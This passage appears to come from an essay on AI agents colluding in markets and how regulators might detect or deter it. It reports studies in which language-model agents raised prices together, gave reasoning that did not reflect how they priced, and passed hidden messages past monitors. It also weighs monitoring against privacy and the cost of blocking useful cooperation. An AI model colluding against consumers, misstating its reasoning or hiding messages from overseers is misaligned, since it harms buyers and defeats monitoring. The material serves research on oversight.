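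It is also hard to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents led prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged slightly less and made more of the sales. Fining the seller that raised its price first would not penalize the sellers that gained the most.

### Watching from outside

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared outside enforcement with an instruction not to collude. In the simulated market, two firms chose how much of each product to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. Under the enforcement scheme, a public rulebook listed the sanctions and how a firm could return to good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the sanctions and kept a permanent log.

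Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. Enforcement cut this to 5.6%, or five runs, while the instruction alone did not reliably reduce it. Unlike a real regulator, the scheme could monitor the whole market and impose sanctions immediately. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and concluded that monitoring agents' reasoning as well as their prices isn't enough on its own. The most collusive model openly stated its cooperative intentions, but its reasoning didn't accurately reflect how it set prices. The model whose reasoning most accurately reflected its pricing still charged more than the competitive price.

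Agents might also hide messages in ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages without detection 26% of the time. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini agents to invent a code while another agent blocked any mention of numbers, and the agents failed in all ten runs. Hidden communication therefore seems possible but not guaranteed, at least for these older models.

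Monitoring also reduces privacy. Trusted hardware that lets an inventor and an investor negotiate in secret could also let Alice and Bob fix prices in secret, but a regulator who can read cartel messages can also read legitimate trade secrets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with enough access to run the models involved. Investigating only after something goes wrong would expose fewer secrets than constant monitoring, but it can't prevent the original harm.

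### What it costs to block cooperation

Outsiders also benefit from cooperation. Patients gain when the agents of Alice, Bob and Carol deliver vaccines on time, although they signed no agreement. In the queueing experiment, a ban on guarantees would have let B complete its first stage, but then nobody could have finished the whole job.

Suppose agents propose 100 joint projects. Ninety would each benefit outsiders by 10, and the other ten would each harm them by 40. If all the projects go ahead, outsiders gain 900 − 400 = 500, so a complete ban would make them worse off. A check that stops eight of the ten harmful projects cuts the harm to 80. But if it also stops 32 of the 90 beneficial ones, outsiders gain 580 − 80 = 500, the same as with no check.

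Larger harms justify much stricter rules. If each harmful project caused outsiders a loss of 1,000, the two that passed the check would cause a loss of 2,000, more than all 90 useful projects could bring in benefits. Outsiders would then be better off if no project went ahead, unless someone could build a better check.
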